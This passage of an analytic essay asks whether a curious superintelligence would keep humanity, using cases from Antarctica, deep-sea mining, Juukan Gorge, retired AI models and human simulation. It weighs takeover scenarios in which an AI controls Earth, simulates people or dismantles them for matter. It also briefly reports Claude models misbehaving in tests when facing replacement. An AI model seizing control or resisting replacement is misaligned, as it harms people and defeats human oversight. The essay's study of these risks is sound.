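| Some land is more promising | 1.2 times higher |
| Companies search the most promising land first | 1.04 times higher |

Costello and Ward then looked for a defensible range for each assumption. Their average for the richest region was $1.23 per hectare, rising to $14 if companies knew which species to test first. The most favorable combination of assumptions gave $300. They also calculated that if a mass extinction left only 62,500 plant species, the average would rise to $700 per hectare, which is perhaps enough to protect some land, but only after most of the species were gone.

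Companies' behavior fits the low estimates. The best-known agreement was between the drug company Merck and Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute. Merck invested less than $5 million, and by 2002 the partnership had led to no major discovery that benefited both Merck and conservation.

These models leave out a great deal. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, note that most earlier estimates had not considered the full benefit to society. If a drug were worth ten times as much to the world as to its maker, the first formula would give nearly $600 per hectare instead of $21. An AI might count all of that benefit, and it might also want to know things about a forest that have nothing to do with drugs. Resources' *Biodiversity Prospecting* adds that new products may not be the most important reason to preserve species.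 But redundancy is a problem for other kinds of knowledge too, since a biologist who has studied a thousand similar beetles will usually learn less from the next one.

### Antarctica

No one has mined Antarctica commercially, and international law forbids it. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, agreeing to use the continent only for peaceful purposes and to let scientists work freely there. In 1991 the treaty's members signed a protocol in Madrid that designates Antarctica as "a natural reserve, devoted to peace and science" and bans all mineral activity except scientific research. This seems to fit the argument from curiosity, since powerful governments have kept a continent intact and given science as a reason.

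Science did help bring the treaty about. All twelve countries had taken part in the International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958, a worldwide research program in which American and Soviet scientists both worked in Antarctica. The continent has been worth studying. British scientists discovered the ozone hole there in 1985, and drillers have recovered ice that records 800,000 years of climate.

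But the governments also had a territorial dispute to contain. Seven of them claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. The treaty let each country keep its position but not strengthen it. Research suited this arrangement because a country could do it anywhere on the continent without conceding the land to a rival. Research also became a way to gain influence, since countries that join the treaty later can vote on Antarctic affairs only if they do substantial research there.

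The same governments came close to allowing mining, which the 1959 treaty didn't mention. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, the members began working on rules, and in 1988 they adopted a convention that would have let companies mine under certain conditions. Scientific interest in the continent did not stop them. The convention failed because Australia and France turned against it in 1989, after environmental groups campaigned to protect the wilderness. That year, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska and an Argentine supply ship leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula.

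Giving up mining also cost little. Ice covers about 98 percent of Antarctica, more than four kilometers deep in places, and nobody has found a deposit there that would clearly be profitable to mine. People did take what was much easier to sell, including blue whales, which are surely as interesting as a seam of coal. Hunters nearly wiped out the fur seals in the 19th century and several species of whale in the 20th, and fishing fleets still catch krill there.

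The ban has no expiry date, though people often say it ends in 2048. From that year, any voting member can call a conference to review the protocol, but lifting the ban would still require broad agreement and binding rules for mining. The exemption for research may be a more immediate weakness. In 2024, British members of parliament questioned whether Russian surveys in the Weddell Sea, which Russia has said are scientific, were a search for oil. The same seismic data could serve both purposes, so the research exemption can also help a country prepare to mine.

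### The Clarion-Clipperton Zone

The Clarion-Clipperton Zone is a vast area of seabed between Hawaii and Mexico, more than four kilometers below the surface. Lumps of rock called polymetallic nodules are scattered over the mud, and mining companies want them for their nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 2023 Muriel Rabone and colleagues estimated in *Current Biology* that biologists had recorded about 5,600 animal species in the zone and that about nine in ten of them had no scientific description.

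Mining companies helped pay for much of what biologists do know. The International Seabed Authority, which governments set up under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, oversees the seabed beyond national waters. It expects anyone who explores for minerals to also study the local environment. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) counts 31 exploration contracts with 21 contractors.

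That money depends on the prospect of mining. According to IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), an account of the Authority's latest meetings, contractors spent much less on exploration than they had projected and blamed the lack of rules for mining. The Authority's legal and technical commission called some of their scientific studies excellent, but said many contractors needed to explain better how their work would help assess the effects of mining.

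One such assessment appeared in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in December 2025. It covered a test in 2022, when The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, ran a collecting machine in the zone and brought up more than 3,000 tonnes of nodules. Eva Stewart of London's Natural History Museum and her colleagues collected animals from the mud before the test and again two months after it. They reported 37 percent fewer animals and 32 percent fewer species in the machine's tracks. Where only stirred-up sediment had settled, the number of animals did not fall, but the balance between species changed.

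The company funded the research, which if anything makes the finding of damage more credible. Two months is too short to show whether the animals will return, but a much older test gives some indication. In March 2025 another team reported that the tracks a machine left in the zone in 1979 were still visible after 44 years. Some small, mobile animals had come back, but larger animals that live fixed in one place were still scarce. Some animals live on the nodules, which grow only a few millimeters in a million years, so removing them is effectively irreversible.

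Like the exploratory oil wells in Fisher and Hanemann's example, both tests gave scientists information they could get only by doing some damage. But scientists can answer many of their questions with one small test. Commercial mining would cover a far larger area and destroy animals that nobody had examined.

### Who decides about the seabed

The Authority has worked on its rules since 2000. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) explains that the Authority has never authorized commercial mining. Its members again failed to finish the rules in July 2026, and negotiations will continue into 2027. By the end of the July meetings, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause until scientists know more, according to IISD. Their position applies the idea of quasi-option value to policy. Other members want to start mining and object to the delay. Vanuatu asked the Assembly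 to consider how much evidence would be enough, but delegates reached no consensus.

The United States never joined the convention. On April 24, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits in American waters and in international waters, under a 1980 law that the government had hardly used. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company has applied to mine the international seabed. The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that mining without its approval would violate international law. At the July meetings, the Authority nevertheless extended the exploration contract of another of the company's subsidiaries, while an inquiry into possible breaches by contractors continued.

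The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the American applications, had approved none of them by then, but it has moved several forward since the order. In June 2026, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. announced that NOAA had found its application in "substantial compliance" (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). On September 30, conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying The Metals Company's exploration application without letting the public see the studies of the exploration's likely effects (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision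 Next Month*, 2026).

*Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) describes a private company's bid of $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of American waters. That is about 47 cents per hectare, less than half of Costello and Ward's average for the knowledge in the richest land. The bid was for the chance to explore, so it doesn't measure the minerals' value, but it shows how little a company may have to pay for access to unexplored nature when nobody bids on behalf of those who would rather study it.

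So far, cost has probably protected the zone more than curiosity has. Scientists have known about nodules since the *Challenger* expedition found them in 1873, and companies tested ways to collect them in the 1970s, but nobody has yet mined them commercially. Distrust between governments has kept the Authority's rules unfinished, which has held back the companies that need its permission. But a main reason for the American order is the wish to depend less on rival countries for metals.

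### Leaving some of it alone

Even supporters of seabed mining generally accept that some areas should stay unmined. The Authority's exploration rules provide for "preservation reference zones," where nobody may mine, so that scientists can compare them with mined areas. Stewart and her colleagues needed such a comparison. The number of animals was also changing in places the machine hadn't touched, probably because the food supply from the surface varied. Without those places, they could not have told how much of the change was due to mining.

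A reference zone needs to be large enough for its animals to live normally and similar enough to the mined area for a fair comparison. It doesn't need to include every species, so a company could satisfy scientists who want to measure the effects of mining and still wipe out animals that live only where it mines.

The Authority has also closed 13 much larger areas to mining, covering nearly 2 million square kilometers, about a third of the zone. It created them to protect biodiversity as well as to allow comparisons. But it had already granted many exploration contracts when it chose the first nine in 2012, so it placed them mostly around the edges. A study of one of these areas found that it only partly resembled the contract areas to its south. A reserve costs least where nobody wants to mine, but it may not contain the animals that mining threatens.

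### A power without rivals

Antarctica has been protected mainly by the cost of mining under its ice and the objections of other powers. A superintelligence in sole control of the Earth could probably mine there more cheaply than any company could, and no other power would object. If curiosity were its only remaining reason for restraint, it might set aside something like a reference zone.

Serving as a comparison group could be better for people than being kept as specimens. A scientist who wants to know what an intervention has done needs a group that nobody has interfered with, so an AI that was changing the Earth or its people would have some reason to leave a population alone. Those people might live quite freely, but the AI would need only enough of them for the comparison, and it could give them the land it wanted least.

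If several AIs shared the Earth, they might treat it more like governments have treated Antarctica. None could take the planet without a fight, and all of them could study it without giving up their claims to it. An agreement like the Antarctic one could protect far more of the Earth than any single AI would have kept out of curiosity. It would be most secure while nobody had a profitable use for the planet. The seabed agreement shows how it could start to fail, since one power never joined and a company is ready to start mining.

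## Records and models in place of the original

A company can sometimes clear a site and still keep much of the knowledge in it by paying scientists to record what is there first. An AI could record people in the same way, and could also build models that it uses to answer questions about people without needing them. The more these records and models leave out, the more reason a curious agent has to keep the people themselves.

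### Juukan Gorge

Juukan Gorge is in the Pilbara, an iron-mining region of Western Australia, on the land of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) people. In 2008 archaeologists dug a test pit in Juukan 2, a rock shelter in the gorge. In 2013 the mining company Rio Tinto got a minister's consent to destroy Juukan 2 and another shelter there, and in 2014 the archaeologists returned to save what they could. Rio Tinto blew up both shelters in May 2020.

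*A 47,000 year archaeological and palaeoenvironmental record from Juukan 2 rockshelter* (Slack, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes what the two digs produced. The archaeologists opened fifteen one-meter squares in a chamber about ten meters wide and ten deep. They removed about 22 cubic meters of sediment and found 7,309 flaked stone artifacts, one of the largest excavated collections in the Pilbara. People had used the shelter for 47,000 years, even in the driest part of the last ice age, when they abandoned several other sites in the region. DNA from a plait of human hair, about 3,000 years old, linked the people whose hair it was to today's PKKP people.

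The team ran out of time and abandoned some squares before reaching bedrock. In two others, it threw away the upper layers to reach the oldest ones in the last days of the dig.

Later excavation showed that the record was incomplete. Since the blast, archaeologists have cleared about 150 cubic meters of rubble from the shelter's collapsed roof and back wall, according to *Results from Juukan Gorge show 47,000 years of Aboriginal heritage was destroyed* (2024). Underneath they found more plaited hair, shell beads that people had probably brought from the coast, and pieces of the jaw of a Tasmanian devil, an animal that died out on the Australian mainland more than 3,000 years ago. These survived only because the explosion left part of the deposit in place, and nobody knows what it destroyed.

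Rio Tinto wanted about eight million tons of high-grade ore. Its chief executive valued the decision at about $135 million, according to Engineering News' *Rio Tinto's prize for blowing up ancient history*. That is about 3 percent of what the company's iron ore division earned in the first half of 2020. (SBS's *'Inexcusable'* gives $188 million, probably the same sum in Australian dollars.) Rio Tinto had considered three other plans that would have spared the shelters, but SBS reports that the company never showed them to the PKKP.

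In an interim report that December, a parliamentary inquiry called the destruction "inexcusable." It concluded that Rio Tinto had known what the site was worth "but blew it up anyway" (*Rio Tinto should pay for sacred caves blast*, 2020). It recommended that the company pay restitution, rebuild the site and permanently stop mining in the area, according to Courthouse News. In its final report, the inquiry recommended giving Aboriginal landowners the right to withhold consent to projects on their land (Allam, *Juukan Gorge inquiry calls for overhaul of Australia's 'grossly inadequate' Aboriginal heritage laws*, 2021). The inquiry's chair said the case was "not unique."

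Six years before the blast, the 2014 dig showed that the site was more than twice as old as archaeologists had thought. But the minister had already consented, and state law did not let anyone renegotiate a consent because of new information, as CAMD's *How significant does something have to be* explains. By the keep-or-use rule, the timing was especially bad because the law eliminated the quasi-option value of those six years.

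An agent that could revise its own decisions would avoid this mistake. But an agent that cared only about information might still have mined the gorge after a longer and more careful dig.

### When a record may justify destruction

Archaeologists use the term "preservation by record" for fully excavating a site because it is about to be destroyed. The practice is common in Britain, where planned construction prompts most archaeology, according to the Council for British Archaeology (2026).

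According to the English planning guidance *Historic environment* (2019), the fact that archaeologists could record a site "should not be a factor" when planners decide whether to permit its loss. Planners must justify the loss on other grounds, and the guidance asks for a public record only after they have done so.

A purely curious planner would do the opposite and decide whether to keep the original largely by how good the record is. The English rule makes sense because information is only "part of the public value" of old places, as the guidance puts it. But the rule also protects information, because a developer who could win permission by promising a good record would have a reason to exaggerate its quality, and archaeologists can record only what they know how to look for.

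The government has proposed a weaker rule. In the *Draft National Planning Policy Framework* (2025), the ability to record evidence "should not be a decisive factor," which would allow planners to give it some weight. Under the draft, developers should also leave archaeological remains in the ground wherever feasible. MHCLG, the ministry responsible for planning, reorganized the policies on archaeology in its *Government response to the proposed reforms to the National Planning Policy Framework* (August 2026), but the heritage chapter does not discuss the change from "a factor" to "a decisive factor."

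### Retired AI models

AI companies face a similar choice about their own products. When a developer releases a new language model, it usually stops running an older one to free up computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and Anthropic could use them to run the model again. The promise lasts at least as long as the company does, and it also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily but never releases.

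Anthropic listed four drawbacks of retiring models. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and some users are attached to an old model. Researchers still have a lot to learn from past models, particularly by comparing them with newer ones. "Most speculatively," the models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The company wrote that keeping the weights means it isn't "irreversibly closing any doors." This is an argument from quasi-option value, although research is only one of the company's reasons for making it.

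Anthropic promised to store the models, not to run them. Storing a file costs very little, but the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. Researchers therefore lose access when Anthropic retires a model, as its *Model deprecations* acknowledges. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, praised the promise as more than other AI labs had done but asked for a practical way to keep using the old models.

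Anthropic usually stores the models it retires without keeping them in use, but it has made one exception. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but still offers it to paying users and, on request, to developers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company chose this model partly because it was "particularly interesting" to study and partly because many people loved it. The company has not promised to do the same for other models.

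A stored model loses much less than an excavated cave does. The file is an exact copy, and running the model doesn't change its weights, so researchers who retrieve it in ten years can ask it everything they could have asked before. People, however, change as they live. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the possibility that an AI would store people as files, but even perfect files would show nothing that happened after the scan unless the AI ran them.

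### Simulated people

Researchers can already build rough models of individual people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person's responses were over time.

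The researchers then gave a language model one participant's interview, survey answers or both, and told it to answer as that person. They left out the answers it had to predict. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, except in one test, which uses a smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

| How the answers were predicted | Correct answers on the General Social Survey |
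|---|---|
| Random guesses | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| From age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| From the interview | 69.4% |
| From the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, by the specially trained model | 75.2% |
| From the person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation with Claude was about 92 percent as accurate as the participants themselves. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the 2024 version of the study reported 85 percent for simulations based on interviews alone. These percentages overstate how good the simulations are, since giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 percent on the same measure. That crude method falls 20.2 percentage points short of the participants' own consistency. Claude closed two-thirds of this gap, and the specially trained model closed nearly four-fifths.

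The simulations were much worse at predicting choices in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation given the most information was off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated people chose what would earn them the most money more often than real people did. The specially trained model had a smaller error, but only because it predicted the same choice for almost everyone.

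The simulations also exaggerated the results of the psychology experiments. Even when the simulations used the most information, the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times as large as the real one, although they ranked the effects by size well. In one experiment, real people showed no significant effect, but simulations based on demographic facts showed a significant effect in one direction and simulations based on surveys showed one in the opposite direction.

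Predicting a population takes less information than predicting a person. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a system that did not learn from interviews or individual records. On new survey questions, about 4.7 percent of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. For Claude Opus 5.5, which had seen only a few examples, the figure was 3.3 percent. An agent that wanted to know only how opinion is divided in a country might therefore need very little contact with its people.

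Another approach is to train one model on human choices in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), using the results of many psychology experiments. They present Centaur as a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it is only a model of behavior, because it proposes no mechanism by which people think. The paper also argues that the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not humans had produced it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system can match human results without reaching them in a human way.

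This criticism wouldn't matter to an agent that needs only the right prediction, such as a machine that wants to know which of two offers people will accept. But the gold-making machine that studies humanity to learn how intelligence arises would want to understand the mechanism, and so would any agent that wants its predictions to hold in unfamiliar conditions. A model that captures regularities in past choices but not their causes gives no particular reason to expect those regularities to last when conditions change.

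### Simulated brains

Neuroscientists are trying to learn how the brain works by copying it. They begin with a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, they slice a brain very thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope, so they have to destroy the original to get the record.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. The map alone was not enough to build a working model of the worm, because it shows where neurons connect but not how strongly each connection acts or what the neurons do when the worm learns.

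The fruit fly is now the most advanced case. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a map of a male fly's nervous system with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which performed several behaviors, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The emulation has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Its designers used machine learning to predict which chemical signal each neuron sends. An earlier version without a body predicted the fly's motor behavior with 95 percent accuracy, according to Eon's announcement in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*.

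The word "emulation" overstates what the simulated brain does. The brain sends the body a simple signal to turn or change speed, and separate software converts that signal into leg movements. Its neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, unlike those of a living fly.

The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a June 2026 map of how the fly's nervous system interacts with its body. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of behavior, so studying the brain without the rest of the animal gives a misleading picture. Before this work, biologists had complete connectomes only for worms and sea squirts, according to Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*.

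A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the map of the male fly contains, so copying a person from their wiring is far beyond current methods. Language models can already predict many of a person's answers to questions from a conversation with them. A superintelligence could probably do much better at both. Neither kind of model has come close to replacing its original yet, but that is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

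### The claim that no simulation is perfect

Some people argue that humans would stay informative however good models of them became. The online essay *AI Needs Us?* starts from the idea that a map is never the territory. It supports this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given set of data. A human life may have no description much shorter than the life itself, so an AI could not capture it in a short theory.

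This may be true, but it limits only summaries. An agent could still keep a full copy, because a recording can be as long as whatever it records. And as with the randomly flickering lamp, an agent rewarded for compression would gain nothing from the part that nobody can compress.

The essay also appeals to systems that nobody can predict without letting them run step by step. A simulation can also run this way. It may need a great deal of computing power, but the agent can stop it, repeat it and change its starting conditions, which it can't do with history.

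The essay uses chaos as an example. Small errors grow so fast in snooker that predicting the ninth collision would require accounting for the gravity of someone standing near the table. If each collision multiplied any error by ten, measuring the balls ten times more precisely would let a player predict only one more collision. Human societies may be just as sensitive to small causes.

But keeping the table only lets the agent watch the next shot, without making it any easier to predict. A good model can't predict where the balls will end up after one particular shot, but it can simulate a million shots and show how often each outcome occurs. Watching a real shot adds one more result to those. Chaos therefore gives an agent a reason to keep humanity if it wants to know what these particular people will do next, as Musk hopes. An agent that wants to know the range of things civilizations do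 could learn as much from simulating another history, provided its model is right.

One reader objected that a love of learning would also lead an AI to turn people into computers, since it can learn more digits of pi only by computing them. The author replied that a superintelligence would rather study complex things like humanity. This reply makes the argument depend on what the agent happens to prefer, which the appeal to imperfect simulation was supposed to avoid.

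The essay adds a moral problem from the novelist Iain M. Banks. A simulation accurate enough to predict people might contain conscious people, and switching it off would kill them. This would deter only an agent that cared about such deaths. That agent might prefer to watch the original people, but it would already have a better reason than curiosity to leave them alone.

### Why a model needs checking

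A more modest version of the argument, which is harder to answer, is that a model could be good enough but the agent might not be able to tell. In *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?*, the blogger damianreloaded101 suggests that people would be useful because they show where a model fails. An AI that learned only from its own simulations could become less accurate without noticing, while real people would keep doing things it had not expected.

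Park and colleagues' results show how this could happen. Giving the model interviews and surveys improved its predictions of people's opinions and personality, so someone who had tested only those predictions would probably have trusted it to predict how people would play the economic games too. But its predictions for the games did not improve. The researchers found this out because real people had played the games.

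An agent could hold back part of its archive and test the model on that part. This would catch many mistakes, but only about situations people had already been in. No archive shows how a society would change if its members lived for a thousand years. Several models might give the same answer and still be wrong, because they had learned from the same archive.

A model of people can't fully replace them as long as the agent has new questions about them. The people would keep this advantage over the model even if it were perfect, because the agent couldn't be certain of that without checking.

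The value of the advantage depends on what the agent would do with the answer. Suppose it must choose between two plans. It is 99 percent sure that its model identifies the right one, and it would lose 1,000 units by choosing the wrong one. Even a flawless check would prevent an average loss of only 10 units. If keeping people available for the check used 20 units, the agent would do better to trust the model and accept the risk.

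Most decisions that depend on predicting people are about how to deal with them. An AI that shared the Earth with people would need to know how they would react to a new law or a food shortage, but it would rarely need to know this if there were no people. One exception is an agent that uses humans as evidence about alien civilizations, which might still have important questions long after it stopped dealing with humans. Damianreloaded101 concedes that even the value of humans as such evidence might fade as simulation improves.

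### How many people the checks would take

Park and colleagues needed only 1,052 people, about one in every eight million alive, to discover that their simulations failed at economic games. They paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, about $63,000 in total. Much shorter interviews would have been nearly as useful. When the researchers removed 80 percent of each transcript at random, the share of correct survey answers fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

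A standard formula shows how the number grows with the precision an agent wants. If a model predicts a share p of people's choices correctly, and the agent wants to measure that share to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, it has to test about

n = 3.84 p(1 − p)/d²

randomly chosen people on one choice each. For a model that is right 75 percent of the time, the results are:

| Margin | People needed | Share of 8.2 billion people |
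|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 7,200 | less than 0.0001% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 720,000 | about 0.009% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 72 million | about 0.9% |

The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. When the population is large, a sample of 7,200 is as good for eight billion people as for eight million. If the agent wanted a margin of one percentage point for each of 10,000 different groups, it would need 72 million people, which is still less than 1 percent of humanity.

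Rare behavior is a better reason to keep many people, and *AI Needs Us?* uses it to answer the objection that statistics would be good enough. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one person who does something that only one in a million people would do, the agent needs about three million people, or about three billion if only one in a billion would do it. A single inventor or prophet can change a society, so such people could matter a great deal to an agent that wanted to predict societies. They would matter less to one that wanted to predict individuals, or that could simulate many different prophets and see what followed.

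The checks may also have to continue for a long time. A person who has lived through one experiment is no longer a fresh subject for the next, so the agent would need new people, and perhaps new societies. It might not have to keep them all alive between experiments, because an agent that could grow people from stored DNA could produce subjects whenever it had a question. But children raised by machines would not have learned a language or a trade from people who used it, so they would be poor evidence about people who had. An agent interested in culture would therefore have more reason than one interested in biology to keep communities going without a break.

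It would also have a reason to interfere with them. To test a model on new situations, it would have to create those situations or wait for them to occur. Another reader of *AI Needs Us?* suggested that an AI might run "physical simulations," thousands of real planets whose inhabitants live under a partly fake sky. Those people would be originals and could far outnumber the people alive now, but the AI would have chosen what happened to them.

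Fly laboratories already work in much this way on a smaller scale. Biologists who want to check a model of the fly's brain breed flies in bottles instead of catching wild ones, and they can order a new strain when they need one.

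## How robust the motive would be in an optimizer

Biologists breed thousands of fruit flies because a bottle of them takes up little room. Most of what people have wanted to study took up more room or was worth money to someone else. In each of the following cases, people had the power to destroy something they could have learned more from.

| Case | What people learned | Other use of what it took up | Substitutes for study | What survived | What protected it |
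|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, a bristlecone pine | 4,862 years of tree rings | Almost none | Good: cores and nearby trees | A stump, slabs and the neighboring trees | Nothing saved the tree; public anger helped protect the grove |
| Icelandic quahogs | A 1,357-year record of the sea | Food | Good: many similar clams | The shells and the population | Large numbers, and the researchers' limit on live catches |
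| Great auks | Very little at the time, more from DNA later | Meat, feathers, collectors' money | Poor | Skins, organs and bones | Nothing |
| American laboratory chimpanzees | Findings on hepatitis and other diseases | The cost of their upkeep | Good by 2011 | The animals, in retirement | Moral concern |
| Wild chimpanzees | How they behave in the forest | Meat and farmland | Poor | A shrinking population | Mostly guards and conservation groups; curiosity near research stations |
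| The Yahi | A language, songs and crafts | Land for settlers | None | Records, and Ishi until 1916 | Nothing saved the people; curiosity saved the records |
| Isolated peoples | Almost nothing | Timber, minerals and oil | None | At least 196 groups | Law, fear of epidemics, neighbors and their own weapons |
| Smallpox virus | Genomes, tests and drugs | Almost none | Partial: genomes | Frozen samples | Useful research, and distrust between governments |
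| Antarctica | The ozone hole, 800,000 years of climate | Little that anyone could mine at a profit | None | The continent, with fewer whales | Cost, rival claims and campaigners, with some help from science |
| Clarion-Clipperton Zone | About 5,600 animal species | Metals | Poor | Nearly all of it so far | Cost and unfinished rules |
| Juukan 2 rock shelter | 47,000 years of human use | Its share of ore worth about $135 million | Partial: two digs | Artifacts, records and rubble | Nothing saved the shelter; curiosity saved the record |

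Curiosity alone never saved a living original in these cases when someone badly wanted it for another purpose. The forest around chimpanzee research stations comes closest, but poachers avoid it partly because scientists might see them. Scientists most reliably kept things that were cheap to store, such as frozen virus, lunar soil and museum skins.

Individual subjects were easy to replace when there were many of them. *Variability of marine climate on the North Icelandic Shelf* (Butler, Wanamaker and colleagues, 2013) describes an Icelandic clam record with at least three shells for every year after 1175, so it would have had no gap without the clam Ming.

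Curiosity also did some harm. Thomas and colleagues write that researchers and their institutions played an "active role" in pushing the great auk toward extinction. Researchers became involved late, though, after centuries of hunting for food and feathers. *When dates disagree* (Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues, 2026) uses old sightings to estimate that the species may have lasted in the northwest Atlantic until about 1860, 16 years after hunters took the pair on Eldey. The estimate is rough, with a range from 1825 to 1867.

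An AI might differ from the people in these cases. People moved chimpanzees to a sanctuary out of moral concern, and the law keeps visitors off North Sentinel. An optimizer that lacked such concern and was not subject to any court would have neither reason for restraint. People also kept some originals because their models of them were poor, a reason that would apply less to a superintelligence. The effect of rivalry is harder to judge, since it helped keep miners out of Antarctica but also led hunters to pursue the last auks.

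The people who wanted to learn from something seldom decided whether it would be preserved. Anthropologists could not stop the settlers, and the archaeologists at Juukan Gorge did not own the mine. A curious superintelligence would make that decision itself, so its curiosity could count for more than a scientist's usually does. But that curiosity would still have to outweigh whatever else the AI wanted.

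### What happens to fruit flies

In an objection to Musk's plan, Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies." Interesting things are worth studying, but studying them may mean taking them apart.

Even an AI that found human flourishing interesting might lose interest once it had seen enough. Alexander says scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns.

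He also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study people. An AI could dissect a few thousand of them, work out the basic principles and run simulations as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity, if that was good enough. Or it might find that the most complex thing about us is how our fingerprints form, and grow a trillion fingers in vats.

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the bodies and use the scans to learn the general principles of intelligent life. Then it would move on to other subjects and take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

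A defender can answer that flies get this treatment because of what geneticists want to know. A bottle of flies is enough to show how a gene works, but a primatologist who wants to know how chimpanzees hunt or raise their young needs a forest with chimpanzees in it. An AI with questions about societies would be more like the primatologist. This is a good answer as long as the AI has such questions, but Alexander's rats suggest that it might not have them for long.

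Genetics research also hasn't harmed fruit flies as a species, but geneticists didn't save them. Wild flies thrive because they breed quickly and are very hard to get rid of.

### The best use of the matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a mind that valued interesting things above everything else would preserve humans only if they were the best use of the matter they take up. They explain why in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

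Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that loves symmetry. It would not need to keep humans for our symmetrical bodies or the many symmetrical things we make, such as car wheels. It could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical, or build factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently than we do. They think the same is true of an AI that values truth, because humans would not come close to the maximum on whatever exact measure of truth it used.

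Even if the AI needed humans for some reason, it wouldn't need the ones alive today, because it could clone the most suitable person or engineer better ones. Farmers have similarly bred chickens that lay eggs faster than those of a thousand years ago, and others with breasts so large that they cannot walk. Farmers may eventually not need even these modified animals, since companies are now trying to make beef without cows.

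A comment on *AI Needs Us?* applies this reasoning to everything that already exists. It argues that the most interesting things are those created to be interesting. Humanity, like rocks and stars, was not created for that purpose, so an AI that can create new things would find something better for almost any use.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point against Musk in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He grants that people are more interesting than rocks, but says Musk has to "think about maximization, not only comparing to other trivial alternatives." He also thinks Musk confuses understanding the universe with watching interesting things happen in it. An AI that only wanted to understand the universe could make it simpler, and Mowshowitz writes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere."

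The objection is weaker if the AI has plenty of matter. It can then build what it finds most interesting somewhere else, and humanity only has to be more interesting than the last thing on its list. Suppose that the AI can turn each planet it owns into an artificial world designed to be informative. The first teaches it 100 units, the second 50, and the nth

100/n.

Suppose an AI would learn 5 units from humanity if it left us on Earth. An AI that owned only the Earth would replace us with an artificial world, because it would learn 100 units from that. An AI with 1,000 planets has to choose between 1,000 artificial worlds and 999 plus humanity. It would learn only 0.1 units from the thousandth artificial world, so it should keep us. In this example, humanity is safe once the AI owns more than 20 planets.

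Both numbers are open to dispute. Each new world would be less informative than the one before only if the AI started to run out of ideas. If it could make every world as informative as the first, it would gain 100 from replacing humanity, however many planets it had. The 5 units have to be residual information value, which would shrink as the AI learned. Once that value fell below 0.1, an AI with 1,000 planets would replace humanity with the last world.

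### Relics, files and aliens

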